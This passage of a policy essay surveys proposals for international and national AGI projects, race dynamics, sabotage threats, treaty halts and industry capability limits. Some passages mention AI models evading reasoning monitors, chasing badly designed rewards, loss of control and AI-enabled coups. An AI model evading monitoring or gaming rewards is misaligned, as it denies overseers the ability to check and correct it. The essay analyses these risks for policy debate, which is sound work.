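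Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the United States hid the purpose of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. They don't mention that the Soviet Union had spies inside the project. Under a working treaty, a leak of training methods would matter less, because a thief would still need an illegal quantity of chips to train an AGI, but running a stolen model would take far fewer chips.

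Dai objected that a small, secret team in a hurry can't find every hidden safety problem. An enforced ban would remove most of the hurry, and a laboratory with state funding could employ many more people to look for flaws. Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that research moves faster when groups try different approaches, and suggest that MAGIC might instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Such a network would provide internal criticism, but not the open review by thousands of experts that Dai wanted. MAGIC also depends on proofs of safety, which can be sound without covering the problem that occurs.

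Byrnes doubted in 2025 that any of this would be enough. He agreed that a CERN for AI could more plausibly claim to follow an ethical procedure than MIRI could in 2010, but he expected it to share most of MIRI's faults and probably to turn out much worse. The best reply is that MAGIC could stop for years when it didn't understand something, which MIRI could not have done with a competitor close behind. Byrnes would answer that the competitor would still exist, so this disagreement also depends on whether states can enforce the ban.

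### Concentrated power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) accepts much of the old criticism about power. It argues that if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the first project could become a world government whether or not anyone planned it. The project could disarm every army, stop others from developing superintelligence, and choose how much power to give back. Forethought concludes that several democracies should run the project together, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The AI's rules would also forbid loyalty to any single country or person.

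How far this would restrain the United States depends on details the proposal leaves unsettled. If every share counts towards the total, the nine founders have 67 per cent of the votes, barely enough for a major decision, so the United States would need almost all its partners or some outside support. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent that is for sale, and their non-voting shares were left out of the total, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two thirds. The second condition, that two thirds of the founders agree, would still stop it from deciding alone, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

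The physical safeguards also have a gap. Splitting an encrypted model protects the stored copy, but the operators have to reassemble the model to run it, and half the computers would be on American soil. The kill switches are there in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI, but they would have to withstand attempts by American engineers, perhaps with an AGI's help, to disable them.

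Yudkowsky thought that nobody could get a global project with trustworthy leaders, and named Trump, Putin and the UN Security Council as examples of those it should not have to obey. He feared that if such a project did align its AI, its leaders might use the AI to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. He worried about voters as well as dictators, because voters might decide that copies of human minds aren't real people and leave nearly everyone in the future without rights.

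Forethought replies that the first arrangement should be temporary, because people will design a better one after more thought and with AI's help. But one of its proposals makes Yudkowsky's worry more pressing. The proposal would fix each country's voting power in advance, so that no country could seize control by creating billions of digital citizens. This is a sensible precaution, but it also means that digital people would add nothing to their country's vote, however many there were. Forethought acknowledges that fixed votes could become very disproportionate. Under the draft treaty, the permanent arrangement could come as late as five years after AGI, and by then the consortium might already be governing the world.

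### Consent

A treaty's clearest advantage over MIRI's plan is that governments would debate it in public and many legislatures would have to approve it. MAGIC goes further than Forethought's proposal by letting every country join from the start, though for security reasons few might take part in the most advanced research.

The nine founding countries of Forethought's consortium contain fewer than one in ten of the world's people. Forethought calls this unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one nation. It also argues that the loss of representation is smaller than it looks, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. A global vote might even favour authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24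 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

The orders of magnitude measure how many different moral views the project would take into account, not how many people consent to it. The billions of people left out would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else. Even in member countries, a government's signature is weaker evidence of consent than it seems if most voters would rather nobody built superintelligence, as American polls suggest.

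### Provoking rivals

Yudkowsky's other reason for dismissing a global project was that anyone who tried to start one would "simply create a still more dire competitor developing unaligned AGI". He thought another government persuaded to start a project would almost certainly lack the mindset that alignment requires. His warning applies to Forethought's plan. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely if political leaders believe that AI may soon improve explosively, and suggests making them more aware of the possibility. A president who becomes convinced of it may instead start a national project to build AGI without partners.

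The threats that allies could use to bargain are also alarming. Forethought lists several that could induce the United States to share control. US partners could withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China instead, and some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. Forethought argues that such threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by sharing control.

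Forethought also recognises that a consortium close to ruling the world would give outsiders a reason to steal its models, cut their own safety precautions or bomb its data centres. It hopes to reassure them with a share of the profits and guarantees of sovereignty. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers take fewer risks when they would gain something from a rival's success, which supports this idea. But this result depends on everyone believing the promise, and a consortium powerful enough to disarm every army could break it. MAGIC would provoke fewer states because it invites them all, including China, but it would be much harder to agree on.

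### What CERN, Intelsat and the Baruch Plan show

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. It is evidence that countries can share a very expensive laboratory for more than seventy years, but it provides little evidence about secrecy or control. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. It runs the world's largest collider because nobody else has paid for one that big, not because a treaty forbids others from building one. Even CERN has trouble raising money, and Feresin (2026) reports in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* that the funding for its next collider is not settled.

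Intelsat is a better precedent for sharing a valuable technology. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and didn't want the telephone company AT&T to own the system. Intelsat's members signed a temporary agreement two years after Congress committed to the idea, and five years later the network reached every inhabited continent. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5 per cent, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of those decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

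Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The United States had accepted that it might lose influence because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that with AGI the lead might grow instead, and the United States might be less willing to give up influence. An AGI project also could not treat rivals as casually as Intelsat did, which never had to stop anyone from building a competing system. The Soviet Union set up its own network in 1971 and armed forces had their own satellites, but neither endangered Intelsat's members. Competition eventually helped to push Intelsat into private ownership in 2001.

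The closest precedent for MAGIC is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and in 1949 it tested a bomb of its own. The plan failed even though only one country had the weapon at the time. That was an easier starting point than today's, when several companies and at least two states are close to the lead in AI. One failure at the start of the Cold War doesn't prove that such a treaty is impossible, but it shows how hard it is for the leader to persuade a rival to accept inspections while the leader keeps its advantage.

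Hausenloy and colleagues prefer the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers of those chemicals had a safer substitute to sell, whereas MAGIC would offer AI companies narrow systems for tasks such as reading medical scans, which are a poor substitute for a product that might do every job.

### Official backing in late 2026

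No government appears to have committed to any of these projects. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, the moderator called a CERN-like body "a million years from where we are". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there that an agreement with China to slow down would be very hard to enforce, and that he would rather stop chip sales to China. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, and recommends an international standards organisation.

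Hassabis's proposed standards body has more support than his proposed CERN-style project ever had. Sam Altman called it thoughtful and Elon Musk called it a good starting point, but *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that nothing guarantees it will happen. Miotti, one of MAGIC's three proposers, now puts the ban first. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges states to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning.

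## Proposals for one national AGI project

A single government could start an AGI project without waiting for a treaty. Since 2024, several people have urged the United States to start one, usually to keep AGI from China, spies or a few company executives. In the best-known proposal, the state would do much of what MIRI once hoped a careful private project would do.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

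Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a national AGI project, mainly as a forecast, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the US government to have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028, because he can't imagine it letting a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence. He thinks officials will react late and then act very fast, as they did with Covid-19 in March 2020. The government was also slow to act on the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

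Aschenbrenner imagines the AI companies working for the government much as Boeing does, through defence contracts or a joint venture, so the project needn't involve literal nationalisation. The leading laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

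He calls none of the options good but thinks a government project is the only sane one, mainly for security. In his view, no private company can withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence, so China would immediately obtain a superintelligence built in a startup. Protecting it would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, offices built for classified work, and guards for the data centres. He thinks security alone justifies a government project, because theft of the model would wipe out both its developers' lead and their safety precautions.

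He also worries that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them. Democracies already have a way to control such power. Elected leaders command the armed forces, while courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain the leaders. Those institutions have lasted for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that nobody tries to keep nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies an arsenal each.

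The merged project would also have enough of a lead to stop and solve a safety problem, which companies competing with one another can't easily do. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the choice would still be hard. He imagines the project's leaders wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous warning signs, just as they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government would handle this competently, but he thinks that leaving it to startups is close to praying for the best.

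Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States had superintelligence, it would use it to stop others from building their own. He wants a non-proliferation regime, enforced if necessary, and tools to shut down rogue superintelligences created by others' careless projects. This would be a pivotal act carried out by a government. To make it more acceptable, he would bring democratic allies into the project and share the peaceful benefits with countries that gave up their own projects.

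*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts as of May 2026, finds that most of the technical forecasts were doing well but most of the political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. His deadline for the national project has not yet passed.

### What Washington has recommended and done

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, was the first official body to ask for an AGI project. All twelve members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) that November. The report's first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give the industry's supplies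 a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a manufacturer's queue.

The commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. Its recommendation isn't binding on Congress, and it doesn't mention alignment, protection against theft or who would control the resulting systems.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), an investigation for the consultancy Gladstone AI, covers some of what the commission left out. It has about 26 pages on security, from the hardware supply chain to machines' electronic emissions, and about five on the chain of command.

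Officials have since used the commission's comparison for other purposes. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). That November, President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calling for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026) uses the comparison in its headline, but the article is about science policy.

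The Genesis Mission is an existing programme to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI. The order requires the Department of Energy to create a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had to pick at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and had to try to show the platform working on one of them by 21 August 2026. The mission's aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

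The order does not set AGI as a goal, merge laboratories or take control of any company. It also provides no new money, and much of the work depends on funds that Congress has already made available. It does create a few things that an AGI project would need and that a later president could build on, including secure computing, vetting rules for outside researchers and standard agreements with companies.

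### The dispute with Anthropic

The government's most forceful steps in 2026 concerned the use of AI rather than its development. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry for national defence. Negotiations collapsed at the end of February, and President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's services (Capacity, *OpenAI CEO updates 'opportunistic and sloppy' Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, then declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of telling its staff about the talks.

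The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

Opinions about who should control AGI followed the government's order, designation and threat. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman, answering questions on X, put a democratically elected government above unelected private companies and said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the state. He also called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control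 Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026) reports that he told employees a few days later that operational decisions belong entirely to the military. Someone who thinks the government should decide how to use AGI is close to thinking it should build AGI too. But Altman was defending a contract he had just signed, which leaves development to OpenAI.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go much further. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls on the American left to demand that the government use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. Ackerman added the point about compensation after readers took an earlier version for a bailout, partly because France paid generously for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. He objects to a few untrustworthy executives owning a technology that may destroy jobs and that is becoming part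 of the security state.

Ackerman and Aschenbrenner have little in common politically, but both think the technology is too dangerous to leave with the people who run the companies. Confiscation would change who owns it, but the new owner would still have to decide whether to build AGI quickly, slowly or not at all. Aschenbrenner's project is meant to build it quickly.

### One project or several

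Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published in late 2024, tentatively concludes that merging the West's AGI efforts would probably be harmful on balance. It concludes more firmly that nobody should feel sure a merger would help.

A merger would reduce racing among Western companies. Forethought expects the gain to be smaller than it looks, because regulators could restrain the companies without a merger and because competition has some good effects. Competitors examine one another's systems for flaws and publish safety research to look responsible.

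The effect on America's lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's chips should speed up the American project, and a longer lead would let it pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, and perhaps do it more efficiently. It might also blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A single project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. And if politicians had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they would find it hard to announce a pause, even with a long lead.

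One project would also have fewer systems to defend and the government's best help with security, but it would be a far more attractive target. China might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. Merging also wouldn't necessarily leave attackers fewer ways in, since a very large project has more people and buildings to protect than several small ones.

Forethought opposed a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. With several projects, some outsiders have both the expertise to notice misconduct and a motive to expose it, and competition forces each developer to sell good AI to everyone else. A single project would lack both restraints. Its designers could write substitutes into its rules, such as limits on lobbying or a duty to let private companies sell access to its models. But while a company loses business if it ignores its competitors, the project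 could ignore its rules once it was powerful enough.

Forethought puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher should care more about racing and less about coups, and might reasonably prefer one project. But they would also have to believe that the merger would slow the race with China.

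Aschenbrenner could answer that the merger is coming anyway, so people should prepare to do it well. Forethought disputes this forecast, arguing that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but that two can both profit if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build. The government can protect national security through contracts with several companies. It could also keep the leading company from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of any model that took less than a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Forethought also suggests a compromise in which one central project does only the initial training and safety tests, and private companies adapt and sell the resulting models.

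### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a national project and argue that they count against it. The first, which makes the race worth winning, is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The second, which explains why other states would race at all, is that states are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do.

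If both are true, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their existence, and they may attack it before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman find only three exceptions. The first is that the rivals haven't noticed the importance of superintelligence, in which case there is no race. The second is that the United States hides its progress, which is very hard for a project that needs so many chips, power stations and researchers. The third is that the rivals think they have a good chance of winning, in which case the race is close and the United States has no lead that would give it time for safety work. Secrecy doesn't help, because the rivals keep up if their spies can get in and have more reason to attack if they can't.

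A project that avoided war would next have to control its AI. It could gain a decisive advantage only if the AI's abilities jumped very suddenly, since a gradual rise would give other states time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued over how sudden the jump would be. Katzke and Futerman avoid that dispute by pointing out that anyone who expects one project to dominate the world has already assumed a sudden jump.

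They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. A state that races alone gets only 2, because of the dangers, and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. A state therefore does better by holding back if *p* is above one in nine.

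The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, each state would hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. If it were above 10, both would always race. Aschenbrenner plainly thinks a democratic victory would be worth a great deal, so the game alone won't persuade him, and persuading him would require the arguments about war and loss of control.

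Katzke and Futerman also show how a state might race even when it knows the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China builds one if they don't. If they regard those outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. Inspections that brought the second figure below 10 per cent would reverse the choice. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now. The laboratories closest to AGI sell their models to businesses everywhere and use the same chips for research, so inspectors would have trouble telling commercial work from an attempt to build superintelligence.

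Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that two states could go to war because each expected to win. Governments can't count AI capability as they can missiles, so they may differ widely about who is ahead. A state that is falling behind might also hand decisions about launching nuclear weapons to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that AI would upset nuclear deterrence because countermeasures could defeat attempts to find every submarine and missile launcher. If Fearon is right, winning the race would bring less advantage than the competing states think, but a state that mistakenly feared losing its deterrent could still start a war.

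### Whether rivals would sabotage it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think that rivals would stop a national project before it finished. They criticise the commission's plan by name, calling it a "Monopoly Strategy", and describe a compound in the American desert that any satellite could find. The desert location comes from Aschenbrenner, not the commission.

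A rival can bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with training data, hack in to quietly spoil a training run or attack the cooling system, and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. China would have reason to interfere because an American success and an American accident would both threaten its survival. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want governments to maintain it deliberately.

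MIRI wanted one project to stop all the others, whereas under this arrangement the great powers would stop one another's projects without needing a superintelligence.

The history that Hendrycks and colleagues cite is mixed. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They also write that several private "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. If a bid for superintelligence is enough to provoke sabotage, those projects should provoke it too, and a government that declined to start a national project would not be safe from it. A national project would differ mainly in making the intention official. Its planners would still have reason to worry about sabotage even if it weren't certain, because a project that has a short lead and must succeed at its first attempt can't lose many training runs.

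### One chain of command

Aschenbrenner trusts the state with superintelligence because other people can refuse to carry out a leader's orders. Advanced AI weakens this protection, since someone with a large enough AI workforce would need far fewer soldiers and civil servants than a dictator needs today. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies the most likely plotters as leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and warns that established democracies are vulnerable too. The danger grows if AI systems obey only the heads of an institution, if somebody has secretly made them loyal to one person, or if only a small group can use the most capable systems. A national project would bring all three kinds of plotter together and would restrict its best systems to a few people for security reasons.

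Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI aligned to do whatever its operators say would be like a soldier who never refuses an illegal order. To preserve democracy, they argue, the AI would have to put constitutional principles above its instructions, and somebody would have to choose those principles hurriedly and in secret.

The dispute with Anthropic suggests how that might go. The company asked for two limits that many people would consider constitutional principles, and the government cut it off. The government has a serious argument, because an unelected company was trying to restrict what an elected government's army may do. But the dispute undermines the hope that a state project would welcome such limits or let its engineers insist on them.

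The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Aschenbrenner less than he thinks. Gibbons points out that the American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have proposed restricting it, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving individuals so much responsibility, including the heads of AI companies, who decide by themselves when to release a model. Moving AGI from Altman or Amodei to a president with sole authority would replace one individual with another. She also notes that the comparison is limited, because nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful tool for the public to use and improve.

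Aschenbrenner suggests safeguards such as having the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials, noting that Congress and even the vice-president knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. Allies might also hold a veto over its use, as Britain did over the bomb under a secret wartime agreement. But he admits that almost nobody has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like, and he has not done so himself.

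### What a government would add to the old plan

Only a government could bring the big laboratories together and fund them without customers, so that they would not have to sell anything rivals can copy. MIRI never found a way to fund a frontier project like this. Money alone is no longer the obstacle. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each peaked at 0.4 per cent of American output, or about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that this was roughly the yearly investment planned for Stargate, a private data-centre venture.

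A merger could also lengthen the lead by removing the leading American company's closest competitors, leaving only the gap with China. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, nearly perfect secrecy could widen that gap to just over a year, which would meet MIRI's minimum. China's response could shorten the lead again.

A national project would be somewhat more legitimate than MIRI's plan because a president, unlike the plan's operators, can lose an election, and Congress can cut off the project's funds. But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people whose lives the project would put at risk, and the secrecy that protects it from China would also hide it from American voters.

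The state project otherwise needs what the old plan needed, namely commanders who understand alignment and engineers ready to erase the disks if those commanders go wrong. An engineer who erased a president's disks would presumably go to prison. A national project also can't choose its commander, because the next election decides who that is. Aschenbrenner openly accepts this and says the government is necessary whichever administration is in office.

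A government also cannot solve alignment by ordering its researchers to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that letting AI take over AI research at full speed would likely lead to a loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards. Aschenbrenner hopes that a longer lead and serious leadership will be enough. If Yudkowsky was right that two years was too short for MIRI, there is no reason to think one year would be enough for the Pentagon.

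The state is worse placed than MIRI to avoid resistance. Richard Ngo remarked that MIRI's ambitions were too strange to provoke much of it, but foreign governments would take an American crash programme seriously as soon as Congress voted for it. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but a national project could change that.

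## What each side tells planners to do now

Proposals for an international or national project keep MIRI's idea of one builder but change who is in charge. Most people in the dispute over the old plan now recommend something else, and their advice follows fairly closely from what they think went wrong.

| Recommendation | Reading of the past | Old premise it drops | Old premise it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
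| Stop everyone | Alignment was too hard for any project to solve in time | No route through governments is better | One act can end the danger |
| Slow the leaders down together | No developer gets far enough ahead to be careful alone | One project can gain a long lead | Developers can make AI safe in the time they gain |
| Plan for hurried developers | Many small measures reduce the danger | One act has to end the danger | Governments may well not act in time |
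| Keep a careful lab at the frontier | Careless developers set the standards if careful ones stay away | One project has to stop all the others | The people in charge can rightly be trusted |
| Improve strategic judgement | People could have seen in 2013 that the plan was bad | The people in charge can rightly be trusted | None of the six, only the belief behind them that a few decisions may settle the future |

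### A halt by treaty

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compared four possible futures: light regulation of competing companies, an American national project, a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and a worldwide halt. They preferred the halt, and wanted governments to build the technical and legal means to stop AI before agreeing to use them.

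MIRI described such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research, while people keep access to today's safe applications. Because the members wouldn't trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

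Chip tracking limits training because a given number of chips can perform only so many operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 8,000 chips would need a year to perform 10²⁶. Inspectors who could find every group of chips that large could rule out a secret year-long run on that scale. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the anonymous forum user backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Someone replied that the strongest Claude models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

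The ban on research is meant to cover this weakness. It applies to work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If a discovery cut the necessary computing power by nine tenths, inspectors would have to find groups of 800 chips instead of 8,000, so governments would have to prevent the discovery. The research closure that MIRI once required of one project's staff would become law for everyone, and ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. MIRI thinks the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warns that advances in AI could weaken it.

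As Oliver Habryka pointed out in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, such a ban is itself a pivotal act. But it would not require powerful AI, which removes the most dangerous step of the old plan. States that sign a treaty have also consented to it and can later amend it, whereas nobody could have voted to recall nanomachines that destroy GPUs.

MIRI now has to answer the question Yudkowsky put to Andrew Critch about what violence it would take to make unwilling countries comply. Countries would also have to keep up a treaty year after year. As Steven Byrnes understands Yudkowsky's current view, the most anyone can hope for is perhaps an extra decade or two, after which people would need another plan. MIRI's leaders would use that time to make people more intelligent.

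### Agreed limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind, asked the leading developers in November 2026 to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* rejects a race with a "sole winner" and proposes two principles. The first is a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which developers could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The second is that a developer must show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. Everyone would have to meet the same standard, so caution would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable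 models in September, even though this set it back against competitors and it didn't know whether other labs were following similar standards.

They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of about four, and a better model has a lower one. To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show they can still monitor what their models are doing. Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure, suggested one milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would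 verify it.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on text prediction, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, points out that a limit based on prediction alone would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Such a limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, which would wait a while before using a new model to build the next one.

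Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, found further problems in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but still supported the limit. A company could cheat, for example, by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model's perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

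A more serious problem is that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, AI could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues answer that even a temporary limit gains time, and that it is harmful overall only if the later burst does more harm than the extra time does good. They would prefer to limit progress in training methods too, which would bring the companies' agreement closer to MIRI's.

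Yudkowsky's objection that a few coordinated projects can't stop the next developer still applies to any agreement among American companies, but followers who learn from the leaders would slow down somewhat too. In ChinaTalk's example, American companies hold back each model for an extra six months before release. If copying gives Chinese developers about six months of progress, the delay sets them back by roughly as much as it might have helped them catch up, and the gap hardly changes. However, a delay before release doesn't slow research inside the companies. Limits on their computing power would, and ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. An agreement among companies could therefore delay AI development by months, and perhaps longer if Chinese developers joined, but not by the decades that MIRI wants.

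### Planning for little political will

A treaty and an agreement among companies both need cooperation that may not come. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023), whose title answers Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding catastrophe even if developers are hurried and only moderately careful. Some fairly simple precautions and a good deal of luck might be enough. Karnofsky still thought the risk would be far too high. But if he is right, modest improvements are worth making even when nobody can end the danger.

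Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made the reasoning more systematic in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which sorts plans by how much political will they need. In Plan A, states reach an agreement strong enough to slow AI for years. In Plan B, there is no such agreement, but the US government takes the danger seriously and helps to buy time. In Plan C, a leading company is willing to use up its lead on safety with little help from government. In Plan D, the company won't slow down much, and the work falls to a few worried employees, if there are any.

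Late 2026 looks closest to the third level. Some companies have paused work at their own expense, but only for weeks. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

Some invented figures show how planners might choose which level of political will to prepare for. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a strong agreement, which would leave a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 50 per cent chance of a hurried race, which would carry a 40 per cent risk. Preparation that halves the risk under an agreement would lower the overall risk by half a percentage point, while preparation that cuts the risk in a race from 40 to 38 per cent would lower it by one point. A campaign that raised the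 chance of an agreement to 10 per cent and reduced the chance of a race to 45 per cent would also lower it by one point. People who agree about the present level of political will can still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how easily anyone can change it.

MIRI's 2017 strategy made little allowance for this, since it relied on an adequate project that MIRI admitted did not exist. Planning according to political will corrects that mistake but risks the opposite one, where everybody prepares for a race and nobody tries to prevent it.

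### A careful lab at the frontier

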